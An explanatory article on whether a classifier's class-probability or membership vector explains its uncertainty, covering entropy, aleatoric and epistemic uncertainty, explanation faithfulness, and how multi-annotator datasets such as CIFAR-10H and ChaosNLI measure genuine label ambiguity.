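# Can a Model's Learned Category Memberships Explain Its Uncertainty About Labels?

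## What is a membership vector, and what would make it an explanation?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might assign a photograph to a species or a handwritten digit to a number from 0 to 9. Before choosing a label, most modern classifiers compute a membership vector, which is a list of non-negative numbers that usually add up to 1. Each number represents how far the input belongs to one of the categories. Researchers also call this list a class probability vector, a label distribution, a posterior or a set of fuzzy memberships, depending on the field and on how the model computes it.

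Suppose a classifier is given a scanned digit and computes 0.55 for "4", 0.42 for "9", 0.03 for "7" and almost zero for the other seven digits. It answers "4". Most people who see this vector will conclude that the classifier is unsure, and that it is unsure because the digit looks partly like a 4 and partly like a 9.

Published papers also interpret vectors this way. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019), a study of how small networks learn from large ones, suggests that high probabilities for several classes might mean that the image lies close to a decision boundary between them. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) goes further. It describes several networks trained on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, shows the test digits on which they disagreed most and least, and concludes from visual inspection that its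 measures "capture meaningful ambiguity". It uses the same phrase for a test on images of letters, which were not in the training data. But a cleanly printed B is a clear letter, not a digit that could be either an 8 or a 3, and a network that can only answer with digits will still distribute its probabilities among them somehow.

### Where the numbers come from

The commonest membership vector is the output of a softmax, the last step of most neural classifiers. The network computes a raw score $z_i$ for each category, and the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

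$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The constant $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher value gives a softer vector, meaning one with its weight spread more evenly. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes this effect and uses such vectors to train a small network on the outputs of a larger one. Training compares the output with a target. The target can be a one-hot label, which puts all its weight on one category (here a 1 for "4" and nine zeros), or a soft label, which spreads the weight over several.

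Some vectors exist only during training. *Dive into Ambiguity* (She, Hu and colleagues, 2021) classifies facial expressions, which annotators often label differently. For each of the C expressions, it adds a temporary branch to the network and trains that branch only on images of the other expressions. When an image is labelled "anger", the branch trained without "anger" estimates what else the image might show, as a distribution over the remaining C − 1 expressions. The main branch learns from both the label and this distribution. The temporary branches are removed before deployment.

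A latent class model assumes that each item has a hidden true category and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each category given the evidence. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method does this for items labelled by several fallible annotators. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) count it among the approaches that treat conflicting annotations as noise around a single recoverable truth. Under that assumption, posterior probabilities of 0.55 and 0.42 for two categories can only mean that the evidence has not settled which one the digit belongs to, not that the digit is a bit of both.

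There are two other kinds of membership vector. Some networks output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over probability vectors) instead of a single probability vector. In other networks, an intermediate layer computes concept scores, which are scores for human-named properties, before a later layer picks the label.

The numbers in a membership vector need not add up to 1, and whether they do affects what they can mean. *Fuzzy Label* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) labels one landscape photograph in several ways. The one-hot label is "scenery" and nothing else. The label distribution is 0.35 scenery, 0.22 water, 0.18 mountain, 0.16 sky and 0.08 cruise ship. The fuzzy memberships are 0.90 scenery, 0.60 mountain, 0.50 water, 0.40 sky, 0.10 cruise ship and 0.05 plain, which add up to 2.55. In the distribution, raising water's share must lower another share, such as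 mountain's, even though the photograph shows both. The constraint doesn't cause this problem for handwritten digits, because the writer of a digit means only one.

Softmax vectors and Dirichlet parameters are outputs that the model gives along with its answer, while concept scores are internal. A latent class posterior can be either, and the distributions of She and colleagues are not part of the finished model. An internal vector can't be compared directly with the labels people give, as an output can. *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (Kirchhof, 2024) adds uncertainty estimates to the internal vectors of image models. Kirchhof calls these estimates "unobservables about unobservables" and has to tie them to something observable before he can test them.

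### Entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

The usual measure of how spread out a vector is goes by the name of entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A one-hot vector has an entropy of 0, an even split between two digits has 0.69, and an even split over all ten digits has 2.30. The example vector has an entropy of 0.33 + 0.36 + 0.11, or about 0.80 nats, slightly more than an even split between two digits.

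Entropy depends only on the sizes of the numbers, not on which labels they belong to. Moving the 0.42 from "9" to "0" leaves the entropy at 0.80, though a digit halfway between a 4 and a 0 would be unusual. High entropy also doesn't require that anyone be unsure. The landscape's label distribution has an entropy of about 1.5 nats, nearly twice that of the digit, even though water, mountain and sky are all clearly visible in the photograph.

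Real uncertainty is usually divided into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much training data there is, because the input does not determine the label. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more data would reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions: whether a tossed coin will show head or tail, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, which is epistemic, but not the uncertainty about the coin, which is aleatoric.

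Hüllermeier and Waegeman stress that the division depends on the setting, since two classes that overlap may become separable if each input includes a second measurement. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, makes the same concession about "irreducible" uncertainty. For example, a tablet that recorded the pen's movement might well identify many digits that are ambiguous in a scan. The division also depends on the task. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, insist that people define the task and that the data do not contain it. Pavlovic and colleagues give the example of a digit that the writer meant as a 7 but most readers take for a 1. Whether it counts as ambiguous depends on whether the label should record what the writer meant or what readers see.

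Even with the setting fixed, some uncertainty fits neither category. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves this with a construction in which the label depends entirely on one hidden yes-or-no fact. No amount of data from the deployment distribution reveals this fact, so log 2 nats of uncertainty remain, but a single observation of another kind removes all of it. "More data would help" therefore means that more data of some particular kind would help. For the digit, that might mean collecting more scans, adding more annotators or asking the writer which digit they meant.

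### Four ways to arrive at 0.55, 0.42, 0.03

The simplest cause is an ambiguous image. The top of the digit might be almost closed, so that out of 100 careful readers, about 55 would answer "4", 42 would answer "9" and 3 would answer "7". A network that has learned from enough such judgements (the subject of the next section) could reproduce those proportions.

A smoothing setting can also produce such a vector. Suppose a network at temperature 1 gives 0.94 to "4", 0.06 to "9" and practically nothing to "7", an entropy of 0.24 nats. If the temperature is raised to 10, then with suitable raw scores the softmax returns 0.55, 0.42 and 0.03. Neither the image nor the network has changed, and the answer is still "4". Label smoothing, a common training trick, changes the training targets by taking a little weight from the correct label and sharing it out over all categories. *Self-Knowledge Distillation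 with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) describes it as equivalent to learning from a teacher that gives uniform probabilities on any input. Such a teacher has no preference for "9", so label smoothing alone would not produce this vector, whereas raising the temperature would magnify any slight preference the network already has.

A membership vector can also be spread out because the network had too little training data. Many people write a 4 with a closed, pointed top, and any reader recognises it. If the training set has only a few of these 4s, and most of its closed tops belong to 9s, a network may well split its numbers between 4 and 9, but it won't necessarily do so. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) found that softmax entropy on unfamiliar inputs could be low, high or anything in between for different networks with the same training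 data. When they trained networks on larger and larger parts of a digit collection that included ambiguous images, the average softmax entropy stayed about the same. So scarce data can spread a vector out, but the amount of spread is a poor measure of how scarce the data were.

The last cause is averaging. Practitioners often train several networks and report the mean of their vectors, and a mean hides how it came about. For an ensemble of this kind, Mukhoti and colleagues use a standard identity:

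entropy of the average = disagreement between members + average entropy of the members

The disagreement term is a mutual information: how much one would expect to learn about which member is right from seeing the true label. Researchers usually take it as the epistemic part and the average entropy as the aleatoric part. Three invented ensembles show how differently one and the same vector can divide:

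| Members' numbers for 4, 9 and 7 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 0.55, 0.42, 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Half give 0.90, 0.07, 0.03; half give 0.20, 0.77, 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Of 100 members, 55 are certain of "4", 42 of "9", 3 of "7" | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

In the bottom row no network is unsure of anything.

The identity does not establish which cause is at work. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that with finite data its terms are only estimates of what further data would and would not remove, and that the error can be large. In the case of the pointed 4s, if every member of the ensemble learned from the same lopsided collection, they may all give 0.55, 0.42 and 0.03. The identity then assigns the whole 0.80 to the aleatoric term, although a few hundred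 more 4s would remove that uncertainty. Researchers also disagree about what the epistemic part should measure. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) considers two remaining candidate models that are each certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement, but close to zero if it is defined by how many candidates remain, since only two are left.

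### The ambiguity claim and the explanation claim

"The model is unsure because the digit is between a 4 and a 9" combines two claims. The ambiguity claim is that the vector is spread out because the input is ambiguous, meaning that it supports more than one of those labels even for a well-informed judge. The explanation claim is that the model's decision and uncertainty depend on the vector in the way a reader would expect from its values.

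The facial expressions show how the ambiguity claim can hold alone. She and colleagues asked 50 volunteers to judge two randomly picked images. One carried the label "anger", and most volunteers called it neutral; on the other, the two favourite expressions lay only 20 percentage points apart. Suppose that for a face of this sort the temporary branches infer a distribution that matches how the volunteers split. The ambiguity claim is then true of that vector. Yet the deployed network neither contains the vector nor computes it, so its decision cannot depend on it. The vector did leave a trace, because the main branch learned from it, but that is a fact about the model's history. (Nor does every spread in such a distribution come from ambiguity. In another of their examples a crying baby carries the label "neutral", and a trained network's prediction points to "sad". Somebody had simply mislabelled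 the picture.)

For the opposite case, imagine a classifier that finds the 100 training images most similar to the new one and picks their most common label. Fifty-five are 4s, 42 are 9s and 3 are 7s. These counts make up the vector, and they alone decide the answer. It is "4" because 55 is the largest count, and changing a few of the labels would make it "9". The explanation claim therefore holds fully. But the ambiguity claim is false if the new image is one of the pointed 4s that were scarce in training, because every human reader would see a 4.

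Real networks come close to this. Mukhoti and colleagues built a set of synthetic digits, Ambiguous-MNIST, by blending two digits inside an image generator and taking the labels from an existing network's softmax probabilities. Pavlovic and colleagues had people relabel a sample, and the majority label changed for about a third of it. They then trained networks on the synthetic labels. Late in training, these networks gave the correct label (by the synthetic standard) an average probability of 0.84 on digits that people agreed about and 0.82 on digits that people disputed, so human doubt made almost no difference. Networks trained on people's own soft labels gave 0.89 and 0.61. In all these networks the answer is, by construction, the largest entry of the softmax vector. The case is less clean than the imaginary voters, because people did disagree to some degree about four in five of the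 synthetic digits, but in the networks trained on synthetic labels the spread of that vector had little to do with what people found hard.

The explanation claim also has two parts, one about why the model chose its label and one about why the membership vector is spread out. Evidence for one does not establish the other. At temperature 10, the largest entry still accounts for the answer "4", but most of the 0.80 nats reflects the temperature setting. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (2025) notes that most explanation methods address a model's predictions and do not explicitly address its uncertainty.

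### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. A component trained on human-written justifications will produce plausible text, but that text may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with plausible but unfaithful reasons, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

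Membership vectors are very prone to the problem because they can seem plausible without any checking. Fours and nines look alike, so a split between them is convincing, and it would be just as convincing if it came from a temperature setting or from disagreement among the models in an ensemble.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the distinction that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude human-provided correct labels, because an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well. Close agreement between membership vectors and human opinion is therefore evidence for the ambiguity claim but not for the explanation claim.

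Usefulness also doesn't prove that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, although the highlights reveal nothing about its reasoning. Similarly, high entropy can be a warning worth acting on without explaining anything. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat the label "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify, even when a model's designers use it because the model has a built-in membership layer.

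*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing an explanation by whether people who have seen it are better at guessing the model's answers to similar inputs than people who have not. Someone who has seen 0.55, 0.42 and 0.03 should expect that closing the gap at the top of the digit will change the answer to "9", and that no small change of that kind will yield "7". If the vector does not improve such predictions, it fails the test. Internal vectors can be tested more directly, by changing them and seeing whether the model's answer changes as expected. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe an experiment in which a language model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced an internal feature associated with Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld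 contrast this with methods that show only that a description holds enough information to pick out an internal state, since such a description can still be wrong about what the state does. Similarly, a membership vector may hold enough information to recover the model's answer without correctly describing what produced it.

These tests can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine explanations that score or select parts of an input. One common measure tests whether the selected parts are enough to keep the prediction high, another whether removing them lowers it, and a third how well the scores predict the effect of small changes. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They trace the conflict to the measures' different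 assumptions about what an explanation is meant to show. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because every available proxy rests on its own assumptions.

Anyone who offers the vector as an explanation must first state what they are claiming. The claim that the answer is the largest entry is true by definition for a softmax. Testing the claim that the answer would have been 9 if the top of the digit had been closed requires a new image. The claim that the model is unsure because it found features of both digits is much stronger, and testing it requires examining the network's internals. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and argue for judging faithfulness by degree, across tasks and regions of the input space. A vector might be a fair guide to how the model handles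 4s and 9s but a poor one to how it handles letters.

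## How can genuine ambiguity in the data be measured?

The ambiguity claim is about the input, so testing it requires evidence from outside the model. When a classifier gives an image 0.55 for "4", 0.42 for "9" and 0.03 for "7", the obvious comparison is with the human label distribution, the share of annotators who give that image each label. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) defines this distribution as the probability that an annotator drawn at random from a given population picks each label, under given guidelines, in a given context and from a given list of labels. A different population or list can produce a different distribution for the same image.

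A split vote is a sign of label ambiguity but doesn't prove it. People also disagree when they are tired or untrained, and a few votes can split or agree by chance.

### Datasets with many labels per item

Most datasets keep one label per item, so they can't show disagreement between people. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, which adds many people's labels to each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories such as cat, frog and ship. For CIFAR-10H, 2,571 people each sorted 200 images, with an obvious image every 20 trials as an attention check. Excluding the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks left 511,400 judgements, an average of 51 per image.

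Peterson and colleagues chose small images partly because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct categories. A split between "frog" and "cat" labels in CIFAR-10H may therefore result from the image's low resolution, in which case a larger copy of the same photograph would settle it.

ChaosNLI does the same for natural language inference, a task in which an annotator reads a context and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items, about a third of them from a related task with two options. For the three-option task, they chose items from two existing datasets, SNLI and MNLI, on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed. ChaosNLI therefore overstates how often people disagree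 in general. The new labels also show that a majority of five votes can be unreliable, since the most common label changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. For example, one context describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators called this definitely correct, but 93 of the new 100 chose "neither".

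ImageNet-ReaL lists the acceptable labels for each image, but not the share of people who chose each label. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and its 50,000 validation images originally had one label each. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, used six image models to propose candidate labels. Five people then judged each candidate, answering "yes" if they were 95% sure the object was in the picture, "no" if they were 95% sure it wasn't, and "maybe" otherwise. A statistical model combined the five answers to determine which labels to keep. The raters' individual answers are also public.

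About 29% of the relabelled images show several objects or belong to categories that duplicate each other. A photograph of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard, for example, has several correct labels, but as with the landscape photograph, that doesn't mean anyone was unsure. ReaL also depends partly on models. For about half of the images, every model agreed with the original label, and Beyer and colleagues kept it without asking anyone. Any mistake that the models shared with the original label would have stayed in.

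Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, found that about 12% of ImageNet's original validation labels were wrong, that a third of the images had more than one correct label, and that 3.8% contained no object from any of the 1,000 categories. Annotators who could not reject an image of this last kind would have to spread their votes over the categories anyway, like the digit classifier when it is given a letter.

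### Why annotators disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the causes of disagreement by whether they come from the data, the task or the annotators, and notes that they interact. Only some of these causes make an input ambiguous.

The clearest case is label ambiguity, where an input supports two readings. In one ChaosNLI example, the context is a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The 100 annotators split evenly between "definitely correct" and "neither", and a careful reader could defend either answer.

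Disagreement caused by carelessness is not evidence of genuine ambiguity. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reserves the word "error" for annotators who do not follow their instructions. It also cites evidence that annotation managers often treat all low agreement as error, when widespread disagreement more likely means that the task is ambiguous or impossible. In studies that examined individual cases, plain error accounted for a minority of them. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examined 300 annotations of how two pieces of text are connected when no word such as "because" marks the link, and attributed 11% of them to error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that in two datasets of human preferences, over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error.

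Ambiguity that comes from vague or overlapping categories is harder to classify. ImageNet has separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and even an expert cannot tell which one a photograph shows. The photograph is ambiguous by the definition used here, but only relative to that list of categories. Merging the two would remove the ambiguity without changing the image. Similarly, the image of the desk is ambiguous only when annotators must name a single object.

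Disagreement caused by annotators' different backgrounds counts as genuine ambiguity in some cases but not in others. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical annotators judging whether vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. One has medical knowledge and always answers "true", while the other always answers "false". A well-informed judge would know which label is right, so the claim isn't ambiguous. But if two people consistently disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, more information may not resolve their disagreement, and the remark does support both labels.

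Disagreement between labellers usually has several causes. *Categorising the World into Local Climate Zones* (Hechinger, Zhu and Kauermann, 2023) analysed the votes of eleven trained experts who sorted about 160,000 satellite images into 17 types of landscape. All eleven agreed on 77% of the images. Some of the remaining disagreement came from urban types with similar definitions. Some came from the experts themselves, who had all had the same training but whose voting habits differed by more than random shuffling of their votes would produce. The confusions also varied from city to city.

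Asking people to reconsider their answers helps to separate error from ambiguity. For *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 inference items and wrote a reason for each label. They later judged whether each label and its reason made sense, including their own. Chew and colleagues analysed these data under two definitions of error. When error meant departing from the consensus, it varied more between items (a spread of 0.74 on a log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). When error meant later rejecting one's own label, the spread was only 0.05 between items but 1.19 between annotators, though the latter figure is based on only four people.

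Annotators had nine times higher odds of departing from the consensus on items flagged as ambiguous. This is partly a result of the method, because the flags were based on the pattern of annotations. However, annotators' odds of rejecting their own labels were about a third lower on those items. If the items really did support several labels, we would expect annotators to disagree with one another but stand by their own labels, as they did here.

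### Is the distribution the ground truth?

Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024) argue in *More Labels or Cases?* that neither the majority label nor the vote shares reliably represent uncertainty about the label. SNLI's writers intended each statement to be correct, incorrect or neither, so a right answer exists even if later readers can't find it. For the context "A woman holding a child in a purple shirt" and the statement "The woman is asleep at home", 53 of the 100 readers chose "neither" and 46 chose "definitely incorrect". Gruber and colleagues assume that such a split reflects confusion about one hidden class, which they infer with a latent class model. Hechinger and colleagues make the same assumption about their satellite images.

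Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that the assumption ignores variation due to subjectivity or several plausible answers, and that a project that aims to minimise disagreement will discard this variation. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) goes further and holds that, where the data are genuinely uncertain, the annotation distribution "is the ground truth, not a noisy signal to be resolved". Peterson and colleagues argue more narrowly, on practical grounds, that a one-hot label is the best training target only if every other category has zero probability for that image, and that people's confusions show this is often false.

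The defenders seem right that the sentence can support a reading its writer didn't intend, just as the digit meant as a 7 can be read as a 1. But ChaosNLI's quality checks show that even on the strong version of their view, we can't take every vote at face value. Annotators had to pass a test of five easy items and then a training round. After that, one item in ten was a hidden check with a near-unanimous answer, and anyone who scored below 75% on these was blocked. Even so, the annotators' average accuracy on these checks levelled off at about 92%.

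If 8% of votes are slips, an item with no ambiguity would get a distribution of about 0.92, 0.04 and 0.04, which has an entropy of 0.33 nats (0.48 bits). In a pilot study of 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed, Nie and colleagues found an average entropy of 0.31. Slips alone could explain that figure, whether it is in nats or bits, but they could not explain the 50 to 50 split over the parachute. A minority share is therefore good evidence of ambiguity only when it is well above the error rate on clear items.

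### How many annotators are enough?

Suppose 70% of all readers would call a digit a 4 and 30% would call it a 9. If $n$ of them vote, the share for "4" has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}$$

The chance that all $n$ agree is $0.7^n + 0.3^n$. The last column of the table gives the entropy calculated from the votes, averaged over many repetitions. The true entropy is 0.61 nats.

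| Annotators | Standard error of the share | Chance of a unanimous vote | Average estimated entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 37% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 12% | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.065 | practically zero | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.046 | practically zero | 0.61 |

With six annotators, about one digit in eight of this kind would look perfectly clear.

The estimated entropy is too low on average because entropy is a curved function of the shares. It rises steeply near certainty and flattens out near an even split. Suppose two samples miss the true 0.7 by the same amount, one giving 0.5 and the other 0.9. Their entropies are 0.69 and 0.33, which average 0.51, not 0.61. The sample that looks too certain loses more than the other one gains. Inoshita gives the standard approximation for the size of the error, which in nats is

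$$\text{average estimate} - \text{true entropy} \approx -\frac{K-1}{2n}$$

where $K$ is the number of labels effectively in play. With three annotators and five to ten plausible emotions for a piece of text, the error is of the order of 1 bit, or 0.7 nats.

Corrections for a small number of annotators exist, but with so few votes the estimate depends heavily on which one is used. Inoshita applied several to GoEmotions, a collection of texts with about 3.4 annotators each, to estimate how often even a perfect classifier would disagree with a randomly chosen annotator about which of seven emotion classes applies. The estimates ranged from 26% to 39%. Adjusting for careless votes, without correcting for the small number of annotators, lowered the estimate to 20%. Careless votes make the data look more ambiguous than it is, while small samples make it look less ambiguous, and there is no reason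 to expect these errors to cancel.

Fifty annotators are not always enough either. Suppose the true shares for the digit are 0.55 for "4", 0.42 for "9" and 0.03 for "7". The lead of "4" over "9" is then 0.13, but its standard error in a sample of 50 is about 0.14. "9" would come out ahead in roughly one sample in six, and nobody would choose "7" in about one in five. It takes far fewer annotators to show that a digit is ambiguous between "4" and "9" than to confirm the numbers in a membership vector.

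The number of votes needed per item depends on the purpose. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) found that samples of 15 or 20 answers, drawn from those of 1,000 workers, came close to the full distribution on average. But with 20 votes, the estimate of a 70/30 split still has a standard error of 0.10. Pavlovic and colleagues found that about six labels per image were enough to improve training. Errors on single images can average out over the dataset in training, but not in a claim about one particular digit. For a fixed budget, Gruber and colleagues recommend many labels on few items. Their latent class model recovered the borders between classes reasonably well from such data, but failed with many items and few labels each.

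### Ways of asking

CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI take one vote from each person, and ChaosNLI tells annotators who are uncertain to choose the best category anyway. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, point out that this loses each annotator's own uncertainty. If every annotator is 51% sure of one label and 49% sure of another, all of them will vote for the same label, and the distribution will show no doubt. More annotators would not help, because their votes would not record that uncertainty either.

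Collins and colleagues asked for probabilities instead. For their dataset CIFAR-10S, 248 people labeled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, most of them chosen for their high entropy in CIFAR-10H. For each image, participants gave the most likely label and its probability, optionally did the same for the second most likely, and marked any labels that definitely did not apply. CIFAR-10S used about six people per image and CIFAR-10H used 51, and the entropies of the resulting distributions had a correlation of 0.60. Each answer took much longer than in CIFAR-10H.

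A rule fills in part of every such distribution. If someone gives "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, Collins and colleagues divide the remaining 10% equally among the labels that the person did not rule out. A small probability for "ship" may therefore mean only that the person did not rule it out.

Pavlovic and colleagues do not ask annotators for numbers, citing research that people are poorly calibrated when they give them. They also avoid select-all-that-apply lists, because respondents tend to take the first plausible option and think less about the rest. Their 480 annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits separately. A person who answered "no" to all ten put the image in a non-digit category.

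This format also needs a convention for how much an "unsure" counts. Take an annotator who answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9. If both answers count as 1, the annotator's distribution is 0.50 for each. If "unsure" counts as half, it is 0.67 for 4 and 0.33 for 9. Pavlovic and colleagues calculated both versions and then averaged over annotators. A model's vector that closely matches one version may match the other less well, so researchers have to state which version they used for a comparison.

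### A measure with room for "can't solve"

*Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (Klugmann and Kondermann, 2025) defines ambiguity as the probability that an annotator finds the task unsolvable or, if not, gives a different answer from a second annotator who also finds it solvable. This measure accounts for annotators who decline to answer, which entropy has no natural way to do. If "can't solve" is treated as one more category and everyone chooses it, the entropy is zero, the same as for a perfectly clear image.

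Let $q_{cs}$ be the share of "can't solve" answers and $q_1, \dots, q_C$ the shares of the $C$ proper categories. Among people who do answer, category $k$ has the share $p_k = q_k/(1-q_{cs})$, and two of them disagree with probability $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$. Therefore

$$\text{amb}(q) = q_{cs} + (1-q_{cs})\Big(1 - \sum_k p_k^2\Big) = 1 - \frac{1}{1-q_{cs}}\sum_k q_k^2$$

If everyone answers "can't solve", the measure is 1 by definition.

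For shares of 0.55, 0.42 and 0.03 with no "can't solve" answers, the sum of squares is 0.48 and the ambiguity is 0.52, so two random readers would disagree slightly more than half the time. If a fifth of readers found the digit illegible and the rest split in the same proportions, the ambiguity would rise to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.52, or 0.62. Because this increase comes from illegibility rather than from confusion between 4s and 9s, anyone testing a claim about ambiguity between particular labels should report the two terms of this sum separately.

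An even split between two categories scores only 0.5, since a second annotator would agree half the time by chance. Klugmann and Kondermann also offer a version that multiplies the disagreement part by $C/(C-1)$, so that an even split over all categories scores 1. But the rescaled scores rise quickly as disagreement grows. With two categories, an 80/20 split scores 0.32 on the original measure and 0.64 on the rescaled one, although most people would say it has a clear majority.

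Like entropy, the measure is too low on average when calculated directly from a few votes, as Klugmann and Kondermann prove. Their formula for the error implies that, if nobody answers "can't solve", multiplying the result by $n/(n-1)$ corrects this. To show how uncertain an estimate is, they use Bayesian inference. They begin with a Dirichlet distribution that treats all possible share vectors as equally likely, which amounts to giving every option, including "can't solve", one imaginary vote. Adding the real votes gives an updated Dirichlet distribution. Drawing many share vectors from it and calculating the ambiguity of each shows which values fit the votes.

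If six votes across two categories are split 4 to 2, this gives an ambiguity of 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If 50 votes are split 35 to 15, it gives 0.43 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The true value for a population split 70/30 is 0.42.

The imaginary votes matter much more when there are many categories. With ten digits plus "can't solve", there are eleven imaginary votes, so even if six real annotators all answer "4", the estimated ambiguity is 0.74, with a standard deviation of only 0.08. Klugmann and Kondermann warn that the starting distribution can strongly affect results from small samples and that no choice is best for every case. They also treat all annotators as interchangeable, so a careless vote raises the measure as much as a considered one.

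## How can training shape the vector when the data are not ambiguous?

A membership vector depends not only on the image but also on the loss and targets used in training, the mix of classes in the training set, and when training stopped. Any of these training factors can spread out the vector for a digit that every reader would call a 4, and some can also hide real ambiguity.

### Cross-entropy and one label per image

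Most classifiers learn by minimising a loss called cross-entropy. For a target $y$ and an output vector $q$, the loss on one image is

$$L = -\sum_k y_k \log q_k$$

Suppose an unlimited number of readers label the same digit, and 55% answer "4", 42% "9" and 3% "7". If $p$ stands for these shares, the average loss is

$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k = H(p) + \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The first term is the entropy of the readers' answers, 0.80 nats, which the network cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the vector matches the true label probabilities. A vector of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would have an average loss of 2.08 nats. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues call a loss with this property strictly proper in *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025). This property is the best theoretical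 reason for reading a softmax vector as a measure of ambiguity.

The argument needs many labels for each image, but most training sets have only one. Suppose a training set contains 100 scans much like this digit, with 55 labelled "4", 42 labelled "9" and 3 labelled "7". A network that cannot distinguish the scans must give them all the same vector, and the vector that minimises its loss is 0.55, 0.42 and 0.03. A more flexible network can use stray pixels to distinguish them and give each scan's own label a probability near 1, which reduces the loss from 0.80 towards zero. The slope of the loss with respect to the raw score $z_k$ is $q_k - y_k$, so training keeps raising the labelled category's score as long as $q_k$ is below 1, as it is for any finite score.

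*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a simple two-class model. The model multiplies the input's features by weights, adds the results to get a score $s$, and computes the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The labels are random, with true probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, but when the model has more parameters than training examples, some choice of weights fits every training label. If training continues, the weights then grow without limit while their ratios converge. This growth alone changes the probabilities. For example, multiplying all the weights by ten raises a score of 0.4 to 4 and the probability from 0.60 to 0.98, without changing the predicted label. In the limit, the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones stays above a fixed positive amount. A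 nearly one-hot vector is therefore weak evidence that an input is clear.

### When training stops

Wu and colleagues also prove that stopping training at the right moment avoids the problem. The model's probabilities then approach the true ones as the training set grows. However, their stopping time depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice.

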